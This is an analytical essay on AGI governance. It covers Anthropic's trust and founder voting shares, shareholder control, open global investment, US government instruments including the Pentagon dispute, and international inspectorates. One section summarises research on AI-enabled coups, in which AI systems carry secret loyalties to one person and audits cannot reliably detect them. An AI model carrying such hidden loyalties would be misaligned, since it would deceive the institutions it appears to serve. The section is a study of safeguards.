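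As founders leave, fewer people control a general vote. A majority takes three people when there are five members, but only two when there are three. Just before the process starts, two people could direct 50.1% of the votes. If the remaining founders keep the vote during the waiting periods, one or two people could hold it for about eighteen more months. A safer design would reduce the share's weight each time a founder left, so that control passed to others gradually.

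Class A holders then decide general votes and elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose, but they would get this power slowly. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, the board will divide into three groups of similar size once the Class F share is gone. Directors will serve three-year terms, and only one group will face election each year. Companies used to adopt staggered boards like this to deter hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have dropped them because shareholders wanted directors to respond to them sooner.

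The trust keeps its right to appoint a majority after the founders' share has gone, as long as Class T still exists. Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic eventually. Anthropic has also planned for the loss of Class T. If someone with no commitment to the mission came to hold the share, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit, but the new holder would choose the people who interpret them.

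### Whether the trust is independent enough

Critics doubt the trust because others can overrule it and because it depends on the company it oversees. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, and the company still has a part in choosing their successors. Weinberg and Pau (2026) report in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of California's Supreme Court, left the trust to become an Anthropic executive. He had replaced one of the founding trustees only months before.

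This is the most worrying fact about the trust's independence. The rule against holding a financial stake keeps out trustees who own shares, but not those who might hope for a well-paid job at the company. There is no sign that Cuéllar acted improperly as a trustee, and an expert on AI policy may well be useful to Anthropic. Still, a ban on working for the company for two or three years after leaving the trust would be easy to adopt and would remove the temptation.

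The founders also have influence over the board through its nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic, as a controlled company, doesn't need to make this committee independent, and that it uses the exemption to give cofounder Daniela Amodei a seat. Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because the trust elects most of the directors, but using it gives an insider a say in who sits on the board.

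In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) call the trust "genuinely innovative" but want more from such arrangements. Both are members of Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that rules on what users may post. They think overseers should be able to make binding decisions, control their own membership and funding, and come from different regions and cultures. They also think overseers should apply standards that the company can't change for convenience, and publish their decisions with reasons.

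The trust does poorly on several of these. Its only binding power is choosing directors, the company takes part in choosing trustees, and all four trustees in October were based at American institutions. Yoshino and Lemos have an interest in recommending the model they work in, and Meta designed that model to review posts rather than the release of products worth billions. But their suggestion about publication would be easy to adopt. When Anthropic announces new trustees, the company and the trustees praise each other. In one announcement, the outgoing trustee Zachary Robinson said he was grateful that Anthropic remained "in the hands of leaders who care deeply about its mission". The public would learn far more from a yearly account of what the trustees had asked for and what the company had refused.

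Mowshowitz complains instead that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The October membership supports his view: a health administrator, a security expert, an economist and an astrophysicist. In 2023 the trustees included Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Anthropic gave the economic effects of AI as one reason for appointing Bernanke, and describes the trust as a check on how the company "develops and deploys AI". Trustees can choose good directors without being engineers, but if they must decide whether to replace directors over a disputed safety test, they will need technical advice from people the company doesn't employ.

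Anthropic's best defence is that a trust with more power might not have lasted. Investors who feared a repeat of OpenAI's November 2023 board crisis would have paid less or stayed away, and without their money Anthropic would have had no advanced systems for the trust to oversee. Hadfield described stability as a key aim of the design. This defence justifies phasing in the trust's power and making its first version amendable. It is less convincing for a company that can raise tens of billions of dollars in a single share sale, and Anthropic used that bargaining position to give its founders more power.

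Structures like this can also fail without anyone overruling them. The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen trace the corporate structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to concerns about safety. xAI is now part of SpaceX, where Elon Musk controls the board.

### The case for shareholder control

The trust and the founders' share both rest on the belief that ordinary investors would make worse decisions about AGI than trustees or founders. The opposite view has a long history in company law. A company pays its shareholders only after its staff, suppliers and lenders, so shareholders are usually the first to lose when managers perform badly, which gives them a reason to watch the managers. They also share a financial aim that anyone can measure, so directors who lose money for five years have plainly failed by that measure. It is harder to hold directors to "the long-term benefit of humanity", because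 they can defend almost any record as serving it.

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, thinks guardians of a mission can be dangerous because they have nothing to lose. Fortune (2026) reports that he saw the same problem in OpenAI's old structure as in Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted an independent board with authority over the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories, and several American states responded by selling almost $1 billion of their pension funds' Unilever investments. Fried called the Ben & Jerry's structure "an ill-considered arrangement" whose guardians could inflict any amount of damage on Unilever and were hard to remove.

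Fried is right that trustees who bear no losses may be careless with other people's money. But the losses at Unilever fell on investors, who had agreed to the arrangement and could sell. The main worry with AGI is harm to people who never agreed to such an arrangement, and trustees who ignore the share price may be what those people need.

There is some evidence that shareholders notice dangers that controlling founders ignore. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. For years, according to Wang and colleagues, it had resisted shareholder activists who tried to raise the matter at annual meetings. Mark Zuckerberg had enough votes to defeat them. If ordinary shareholders had been in control, they might have forced an earlier change and saved themselves money, although most of them might not have voted for it.

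The weakness of shareholder control lies in limited liability. A shareholder can lose the price of the shares and no more. Take a company worth $1.5 trillion whose directors are considering the release of a new system. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the release adds $200 billion to the company's value, and a 1% chance that it destroys the company and does $100 trillion of damage to everyone else. The expected result for shareholders, in billions of dollars, is

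0.99 × 200 − 0.01 × 1,500 = +183.

If the rest of the world gains nothing from a successful release, it faces an expected loss of $1 trillion. Shareholders would still vote for the release, and they would be right if they cared only about this company.

Most investors, however, also own other assets. Someone whose pension fund holds shares in thousands of companies would lose far more from a catastrophe than one AGI company could earn them. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales have argued that companies should serve shareholders' welfare, which includes their ethical concerns, and not just the market value of their shares. Shareholders who care about a harm might prefer that a company give up some profit to avoid it when undoing it later would cost more.

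Whether shareholders would oppose a risky release depends on who holds the votes. An investor with most of his wealth in one developer would favour the release. Fund managers, who may give little time to any one company, cast many of the votes of people with diversified pensions. Shareholder control therefore works better when ownership is broad and votes reflect the owners' views.

### Open Global Investment

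In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a model in which one or more companies develop AGI and investors worldwide can buy their shares. The companies would operate under ordinary corporate law, with somewhat stronger internal checks. The host country's government would set rules for responsible development, and states could add any international agreements they reached. Bostrom also wants measures that make it harder for a government to expropriate shareholders.

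Bostrom regards the present situation as an incomplete version of this model, which is part of the model's appeal. Companies, stock exchanges and courts already exist, and investors know how to use them. He presents the model as an option that deserves more attention, but doesn't claim it is ideal.

Bostrom compares his model with state-led projects. In a national project like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, one government would control the AGI and foreigners would have no claim on it, so rival states would have strong reason to start their own projects. An international laboratory modelled on CERN, the physics centre near Geneva, would include more countries, but they would have to agree on its funding and powers, and a country in the lead would have to give up its advantage. A consortium like Intelsat, through which states jointly ran communications satellites,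 comes closer to Bostrom's model because Intelsat's members held investment shares, but like the laboratory it would need a treaty.

Open investment can begin without a treaty, so Bostrom thinks it has the greatest advantage if AGI arrives soon, when there may be no time to build a new institution. It also gives foreigners a legal claim on the developer's income and their governments a reason to want the project to succeed. A French pensioner with shares in an American developer has no say in American policy but gains if the developer does well.

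An obvious objection is that wealthier people get more votes. Someone with a million shares has a million votes and someone with none has no vote, although AGI will affect both. Bostrom answers with the comparison to other projects, and adds that shareholders would not have final authority. The company would be bound by the host government's laws, which in a democracy come from voters who have one vote each. But only citizens of the host country get that vote. People elsewhere have to rely on their shares, on diplomacy, or on any international agreement that states conclude.

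Poor people hold few shares, so under Bostrom's model most of the direct income would go to those who are already rich. Even in the United States, the wealthiest tenth of households own nearly nine-tenths of household-owned shares. Governments could still tax the profits, investors could give money away, and people could gain from cheaper goods and services without owning any stock. Public funds can also invest for a whole population. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares on behalf of fewer than six million people.

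The Norwegian example only partly supports open investment, because Norway had oil money to invest. At the offer price, 0.1% of Anthropic cost about $1.5 billion, which is more than many poor countries' governments spend on health in a year. Open investment lets these countries buy shares legally but doesn't help them afford any. A version of the model that gave them shares, or lent them the money to buy some, would meet the objection much better, but it would need donors.

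The third objection is that the host state would dominate. It can regulate the company, tax it, forbid exports or seize it, and foreign shareholders can't vote against any of this. Bostrom replies that the host state would have even more power over a national project. Widespread foreign ownership would at least discourage expropriation, since it would anger allies and frighten off future investors. This seems right for ordinary taxes and regulation, but doubtful for a system that a government believes could decide a war, because no government is likely to leave such a system alone to protect its reputation with investors.

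### What buyers of Anthropic shares received

Anthropic's listing is a useful test of the model because it let the public buy directly into a leading developer. Its Class A shares were offered at $83 and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) puts the base offering at 980 million shares. The company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, which implies some 18 billion shares, so the offering covered roughly 5% of the company.

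Small investors in many countries could afford a share at $83, but Financer's *Anthropic IPO* notes that nobody was guaranteed an allocation at the offer price, and that brokers could receive limited numbers of shares and set their own eligibility rules. Investors who received no allocation had to buy on the market, where the price rose 17% on the first day.

Most people could not invest until much of the company's growth had already happened. Private investors put in $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, and the offer price in November valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. If developers listed much earlier, more people could share in the gains from AGI, but small investors would also bear more of the risk of failure.

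Buyers received shares with the same economic rights as the founders' ordinary shares and the business partners' Class N shares. If AGI makes Anthropic far more valuable, their shares should rise with everybody else's. Mowshowitz reports from the filing that the company doesn't plan to pay dividends, so buyers' income will come from selling their shares.

Investors also received information, because a listed company must publish accounts and warn them about serious risks. The prospectus revealed details of Founder LLC and the trust that Anthropic had kept private for years. But Mowshowitz found its treatment of extreme risks thin. He thinks Anthropic played down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety, to look like a normal company. Anthropic did warn buyers, in a passage that Wang and colleagues quote, that its decisions might conflict with their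 "short, medium or long-term financial interests", so investors who later object to a delayed product will find it hard to claim they were surprised.

Buyers in the offering did not receive control. Their 980 million shares may carry only about 3% of the votes, or somewhat more if Class N is large, and they have no vote on the trust's four directors. All Class A shares, including the founders' own, have 49.9% of a general vote. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports Anthropic's warning that the structure could hinder an unwanted merger or an attempt to remove directors. When elections fail, investors normally replace bad managers through a takeover bid, but here a bid can't succeed without the founders.

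The listing thus achieved most of what Bostrom's model proposes for income but very little of what it proposes for control. Shareholders in the founder-controlled developers, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, similarly get a claim on income with little control. Microsoft is a partial exception because its shares carry one vote each and it is free to pursue AGI itself. Its shareholders could replace the board if enough of them objected to the company's plans, and they also have an indirect interest in OpenAI through Microsoft's stake.

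Public investors have some influence over Anthropic that doesn't depend on votes. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic expects revenue to cover part of the difference, but it will probably need investors again, and a low share price would make raising money more expensive. The price also affects the value of employees' stock, and employees hold votes that could help the founders overrule the trust. If the trustees ever kept an AGI off the market, shareholders could punish the decision within hours by selling, without waiting for a vote.

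## Giving control to a national government

A government can change the laws that give nonprofits, investors and everyone else their rights over AGI. Congress could pass a single statute that overrules Anthropic's trustees, founders and shareholders and applies to every other American developer. Congress also has milder options.

### Seven instruments

| Instrument | What the state gains | What the company keeps |
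|---|---|---|
| Licensing and release approval | The right to block training or release | Ownership, income and the choice of what to build |
| Procurement terms | The right to use the system on agreed terms | The right to refuse, at the cost of the contract |
| Emergency powers | Priority for the state's orders, and information | Ownership and payment for the work |
| Special share with a veto | The right to block listed decisions | Every decision not on the list |
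| Voting stake | A vote on directors and major transactions | Daily decisions, through its board |
| Full nationalisation | All the rights, including income and sale | A claim to compensation |
| Publicly built models | All the rights over the state's own system | All the rights over its own systems |

American developers don't need a federal licence to release a model. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The process can give officials early information but no power to stop a release. China's security assessments are closer to licensing, although they apply only to services offered to the public.

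The main American emergency power is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and fill them before other orders. For an AI developer, that could mean serving the armed forces before paying subscribers when computing power runs short. It is much less clear that the president could use the act to make a developer retrain a model or drop its terms of use, because Congress wrote it with goods like steel in mind. The act also covers information, and President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Even during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress.

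A special share would cost a government less than buying the company and give it narrower powers. In June 2025 the US government received a "golden share" in US Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share lets the government veto listed decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh. A similar share in an AI developer could let a government veto a sale to foreign buyers, publication of the model weights, or the release of a system above some level of capability. But a veto wouldn't let the government force the company to supply a model the company wanted to withhold.

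A government that buys ordinary shares in a company may gain very little control. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chip maker Intel, and promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. At Anthropic, the founders could outvote even a government that bought every Class A share. A public fund that holds AI shares for income, like the one proposed in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), doesn't need votes.

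Nationalisation would override these share classes, but the US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property. Anthropic alone was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. The federal deficit for the first eleven months of fiscal 2026 was $2 trillion, according to *Bern notice*, a Blaze Media opinion column. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave the federal government a monopoly on fissile material and the plants that made it, until Congress let private companies build licensed reactors in 1954. That monopoly was cheaper to establish because the government had built most of the industry itself and had few owners to compensate. With AGI, the government would also have to persuade the staff to stay, since they could threaten to leave together, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

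### The case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for state control in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought it could do this without seizing companies, since developers and cloud providers might enter a joint venture with the government or work for it much as Lockheed Martin works for the Pentagon.

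Aschenbrenner expects AGI to automate AI research and so lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than people. The first country to have it could gain a decisive military advantage, so foreign intelligence services would try to steal the model weights and methods. He doubts that a private company could stop them without the government's help. He also worries that a chief executive in command of such a system might be able to overpower the government, and no company has checks on its leader comparable to a constitution, courts and an army trained to obey lawful civilian orders. A government with a secure lead could use some of that lead to work on safety and negotiate with its rivals, while competing companies would find it hard to slow down.

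The security argument is strong, because nobody can recall a stolen copy of the weights. But it supports government protection more than government ownership. Defence contractors already work in secure buildings with vetted staff, and Congress could require the same of AI developers without choosing what they build.

One argument for national control is that a government can stop all the developers in its territory at once, whereas a company that withholds an AGI achieves little if its competitors sell theirs. The government can't stop developers abroad, so this argument gets weaker as they get closer to the frontier.

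Elections give a government a better claim to decide for the public than any company's board has. But voters can only judge what they know about. Truman was vice president of the United States during the Manhattan Project, and he learned most of what he knew about the atomic bomb after he became president in April 1945. If an AGI project were run in the same secrecy, elected leaders would control it, but almost nobody could hold them to account for it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, a working note from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. If a national project did, it would govern people in other countries who had no vote in choosing its leaders.

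### One project or several

Government control doesn't have to mean a single project, but the two ideas often go together. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024), another Forethought paper, examines what would change if only one Western project were left. It uses "centralised" to mean that only one project does pretraining, so licensing several companies doesn't count.

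A single project could pool computing power and staff, and would give spies fewer targets. It would also end the race between Western companies. The effect on China is harder to predict. If the project widened the American lead, the United States might feel able to slow down. But China might respond by speeding up its own project, and bureaucracy might erode the American lead anyway.

Hadshar and Davidson, who describe their paper as a rough note, concluded that the overall effect of centralisation was very unclear, but tentatively judged it to be bad because it would concentrate power. They would rather people improve the governance of whichever outcome occurs than push for a single project. Their caution is reasonable, since the benefits depend on how other countries respond, while the concentration of power would follow directly from the design.

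One proposal for reducing that concentration would limit the central project to pretraining and have competing companies turn its models into products. The project then couldn't charge the public monopoly prices, or use its profits and its best systems for lobbying. How well this worked would depend largely on who enforced the limit. If the government both ran the project and policed it, only colleagues could stop an official who wanted to misuse the models.

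### How control could turn into a coup

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the most serious argument against a single chain of command. It argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. The people most likely to try are the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

*AI-enabled coups* explains that even dictators currently depend on soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the state, and those people can refuse. In December 2024, for example, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force, and enough legislators got inside to vote the decree down. AI systems that did the soldiers' and officials' work would remove this protection if they obeyed whoever was in charge.

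Davidson and colleagues describe three ways for this to happen. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system, so that it appeared to serve an institution while working for one person. Or senior people could keep the best systems for themselves and use them for weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking until nobody could resist.

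The argument holds only if AI replaces many of the people whose cooperation a coup needs and the coup's opponents lack AI of similar strength. If an army still relied on human pilots and infantry, they could refuse to take part. A coup is therefore unlikely with the systems of late 2026, but the safeguards would be much harder to introduce once a leader no longer needed anyone's agreement.

The report proposes six safeguards. Developers should

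- write and enforce rules against misuse of their systems
- audit the systems for secret loyalties
- share their most capable systems with several stakeholders, so that no small group has them alone.

Governments should

- set principles for their own use of advanced AI
- increase oversight of the leading AI projects
- buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

Rules and principles, such as a ban on using AI to suppress opponents, help only if the president or the chief executive cannot waive them. Audits are limited because nobody yet has a reliable way to find a loyalty that a skilled developer has hidden in an AI system. Buying from several developers is more dependable, since a conspirator would have to corrupt all of them. A single national project would remove this safeguard by leaving only one developer to buy from.

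### The Defense Department against Anthropic

In 2026 the US Defense Department and Anthropic each claimed the final say over military uses of Claude. Anthropic had a $200 million contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The department demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful use", but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

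On 27 February Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said on social media that they intended to remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". His department then ordered its offices to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

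The government had declared Anthropic a risk under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in March and again on 27 August. The statute in that case covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and Lin held that a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith did not fit that description. Lin also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. Officials had weakened the government's case by raising the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, and by continuing to negotiate for a contract immediately after calling the company a danger.

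The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more sympathetic to the government. In the spring it refused to suspend the other designation, describing the harm to Anthropic as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. The statute behind this designation also covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product, and Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic had done so by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. The majority also decided that the department had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's opinions, the opposite of what Lin had found.

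Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked. This worry seems justified. National Law Review points out that a software company that can cut off a customer for non-payment might also qualify as a risk. Every leading AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the ruling could apply to all of them. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment. The court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

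The department has a respectable case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected to letting a supplier of mission-critical AI keep control over lawful military uses. A commander has to know that a system will work when needed, and voters can remove a government that misuses it but not a company's executives. But "lawful" is a loose standard because Congress has written few rules on AI surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the department's lawyers usually interpret those rules first, often in secret. The department could also have let the contract end and bought from someone else.

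Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The designation remains in force in the meantime.

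Parts of the US government can use a new model from Anthropic, even though the Defense Department has excluded the company as a security risk. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department planned to move all its classified work off Anthropic's models by that month. On 1 December, Anthropic opened Claude Mythos 5.2, its cybersecurity model, to vetted public-sector security teams through Amazon's US government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

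Anthropic could still refuse to supply Claude without its two restrictions, and the department could still choose its suppliers. But a developer that refuses now risks losing its business with defence contractors as well as the contract itself. If company leaders and heads of state could both misuse AI to seize power, neither should decide alone on domestic surveillance. Congress could settle the matter by passing a law that limits both restricted uses, which would bind the department whichever developer it bought from.

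### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports.

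The accord is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", and Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). The companies choose their own auditors, and the accord doesn't set a common test. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the message to the companies as "police yourselves". A common test may come later, because the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

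The same people will therefore still decide on a release, but they may have better information, since a board committee that hears directly from an auditor is harder to mislead. How much this helps depends on who chose the board. OpenAI already had a safety committee with power to halt a release. Elon Musk controls SpaceX's board, so members of the new committee there could owe their seats to the executive they are supposed to check. The accord does not rule out turning its measures into law, and an auditor's report would be more useful if an official could act on it.

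### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would require developers to submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before building advanced systems, and to get its final approval before deploying them publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Development of advanced systems would pause until the department had written its rules. Individuals who broke the law could face 20 years in prison. Companies could face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

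The state would gain a veto over development and release. It would not acquire the companies, their models or their income, and it could not order them to build anything. Company boards would still choose what to propose, so a system would need the consent of both the company and the department.

Whether *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would prohibit AGI depends on how it defines superintelligence. In the summary Sanders and Casar released before introducing the bill, the ban covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Under that wording AGI would be illegal, and nobody would need to decide who should govern it. Later descriptions, such as the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), refer to a system that "exceeds" human ability. An AGI that only matched people might then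 be allowed with approval, unless another clause prohibited it.

Another clause would probably outlaw existing AI systems. It bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the first as the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The sponsors' press release said that today's models can automate such research. The article concludes that the bill would outlaw existing systems, and this follows from the text. The ban applies to internal deployment as well as public release, which would close a gap in most of the arrangements described so far, but it would do so by prohibiting the models that developers already use every day.

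The column in Blaze Media objects that the federal government lacks the competence for this work, citing losses at the Postal Service and Amtrak, the passenger railway, though its author concedes that these comparisons prove little. Its stronger objection is that a Cabinet department would politicise AI. The president can dismiss a Cabinet secretary, so the department's approvals would depend on the same person who commands the armed forces. In a dispute like the one with Anthropic, an administration with that power could have withheld approval from every new Claude model, instead of only excluding Claude from defence work. Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court would reduce this danger.

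The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Some groups that share its supporters' concerns have not endorsed it, including the Alliance for Secure AI, whose chief executive asked for "a more measured approach". Casar has since called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. The current bill uses that term once without defining it, so a narrower version would need to define it and also win more votes.

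### A public model

A government could avoid fighting over a company's model by building its own. Switzerland has tried this with Apertus, which two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team trained it on about 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages and published the weights, the code and the methods for reproducing the training data.

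A common estimate of the operations needed for pretraining is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For the larger Apertus model, that gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴,

or about a sixteenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The team's technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano and colleagues, 2025), puts the main training run at about 6 million hours of work by graphics chips. At a rental price of $2 to $3 an hour, the run would have cost $12 million to $18 million. This leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the supercomputer itself, which the Swiss public had already paid for. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX costs $1.25 billion a month, so the same money would buy Anthropic between seven and eleven hours.

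On release, Apertus performed about as well as models Meta had published in 2024. That is a good result for the price and enough for translation, research and some office work, but far behind the systems that might count as AGI. Switzerland would struggle to close the gap alone, since Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, not much less than the country's annual economic output. The United States could afford a frontier project. A contract the size of Anthropic's with SpaceX would cost about $15 billion a year, less than 2% of American defence spending, but the government would also have to compete for researchers whom private developers pay in shares. Smaller countries would probably have to share the cost with other states.

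A public model can be useful without being at the frontier. Building one gives a government engineers who have trained a large system, which is a good answer to the complaint that regulators lack expertise. Schools and hospitals can also use the model if a foreign supplier cuts them off. Apertus, Switzerland's public model, is trustworthy because it is open, but that openness would be hard to keep in a public AGI. Switzerland can't withdraw the weights it has published, which is a small risk with a model of this strength. A state that published the weights of an AGI would give up the power to stop the system. If it kept them secret, the public would again have to trust whoever ran the project.

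## Giving joint control to several states

A national AGI project is accountable, at best, to the citizens of one country. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes the position of nearly everyone else. Only the United States and China host developers of frontier models, so other governments can't regulate these models during development. They can set conditions for using a model in their own markets, which gives large economies some influence. But those conditions apply only after the model has been built, and they don't protect a country from an accident or attack that begins abroad.

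Foreign users can also lose access at short notice. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to withdraw them temporarily, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Foreign governments had no vote on that order. A joint body would give them some right over the systems, and the proposals differ mainly in which right.

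### Four designs

The table compares the main designs. MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium, is a proposal from 2023, and the other three copy existing or past organisations.

| Design | What the body would own | What it would decide | Who would build AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate, like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | No AI systems | Whether developers meet its standards | Companies or states |
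| Shared laboratory, like CERN | Computers and research results | Its own research | Possibly the laboratory, alongside others |
| Exclusive developer (MAGIC) | The world's only advanced AI | Training, release and the sharing of benefits | The body alone |
| Jointly owned company, like Intelsat | The models | Everything, by weighted votes | Contractors working for the body |

In an early paper, *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) grouped the possible tasks for international bodies into four institutions: a commission to build scientific consensus, an organisation to set standards and perhaps check compliance, a "Frontier AI Collaborative" to acquire or build systems and spread access to them, and a safety research project modelled on CERN. They thought standards might lag behind the technology, the Collaborative might spread dangerous systems along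 with useful ones, and developers might not let the safety project study their models.

The UN now has something close to the commission. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments, and the panel issued its first preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI*. The panel assesses risks and governments discuss them in the dialogue, but neither body can force a developer to do anything.

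*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, reports heavy criticism of the idea of a single "IAEA for AI" and describes an alternative in which several overlapping institutions share the work. Joint development of frontier AI has become more central to the debate. Ho and colleagues treated it as one of their more speculative ideas, but by January 2026 Forethought had drafted a treaty for it.

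### Inspectors without ownership

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called for an international authority over any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. The authority would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. The IAEA does similar work for nuclear energy and also helps countries use the technology, which gives them a reason to join. The IAEA's members include 178 of the UN's 193 member states.

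*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes how an AI inspectorate could grow out of national safety institutes. Inspectors would begin by checking whether companies had published what they promised. Later they could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in large data centres. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, though the test doesn't reveal what the chip is computing. The delay also helps to locate the chip, because a response from a chip smuggled abroad takes slightly longer to arrive. Inspectors would visit data centres only at the last stage.

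Some critics reply that AI is software, which nobody can count and seal like uranium. Belfield answers that training depends on scarce physical equipment. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This is a good answer as long as dangerous systems need enormous training runs. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved enough. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models already fall below 10^26 operations, the threshold Belfield takes as the standard for extra scrutiny.

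Another weakness of the comparison is that the IAEA's strictest inspections apply to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, choose which civilian sites to open to inspectors, but they are the two countries that most need inspecting in AI.

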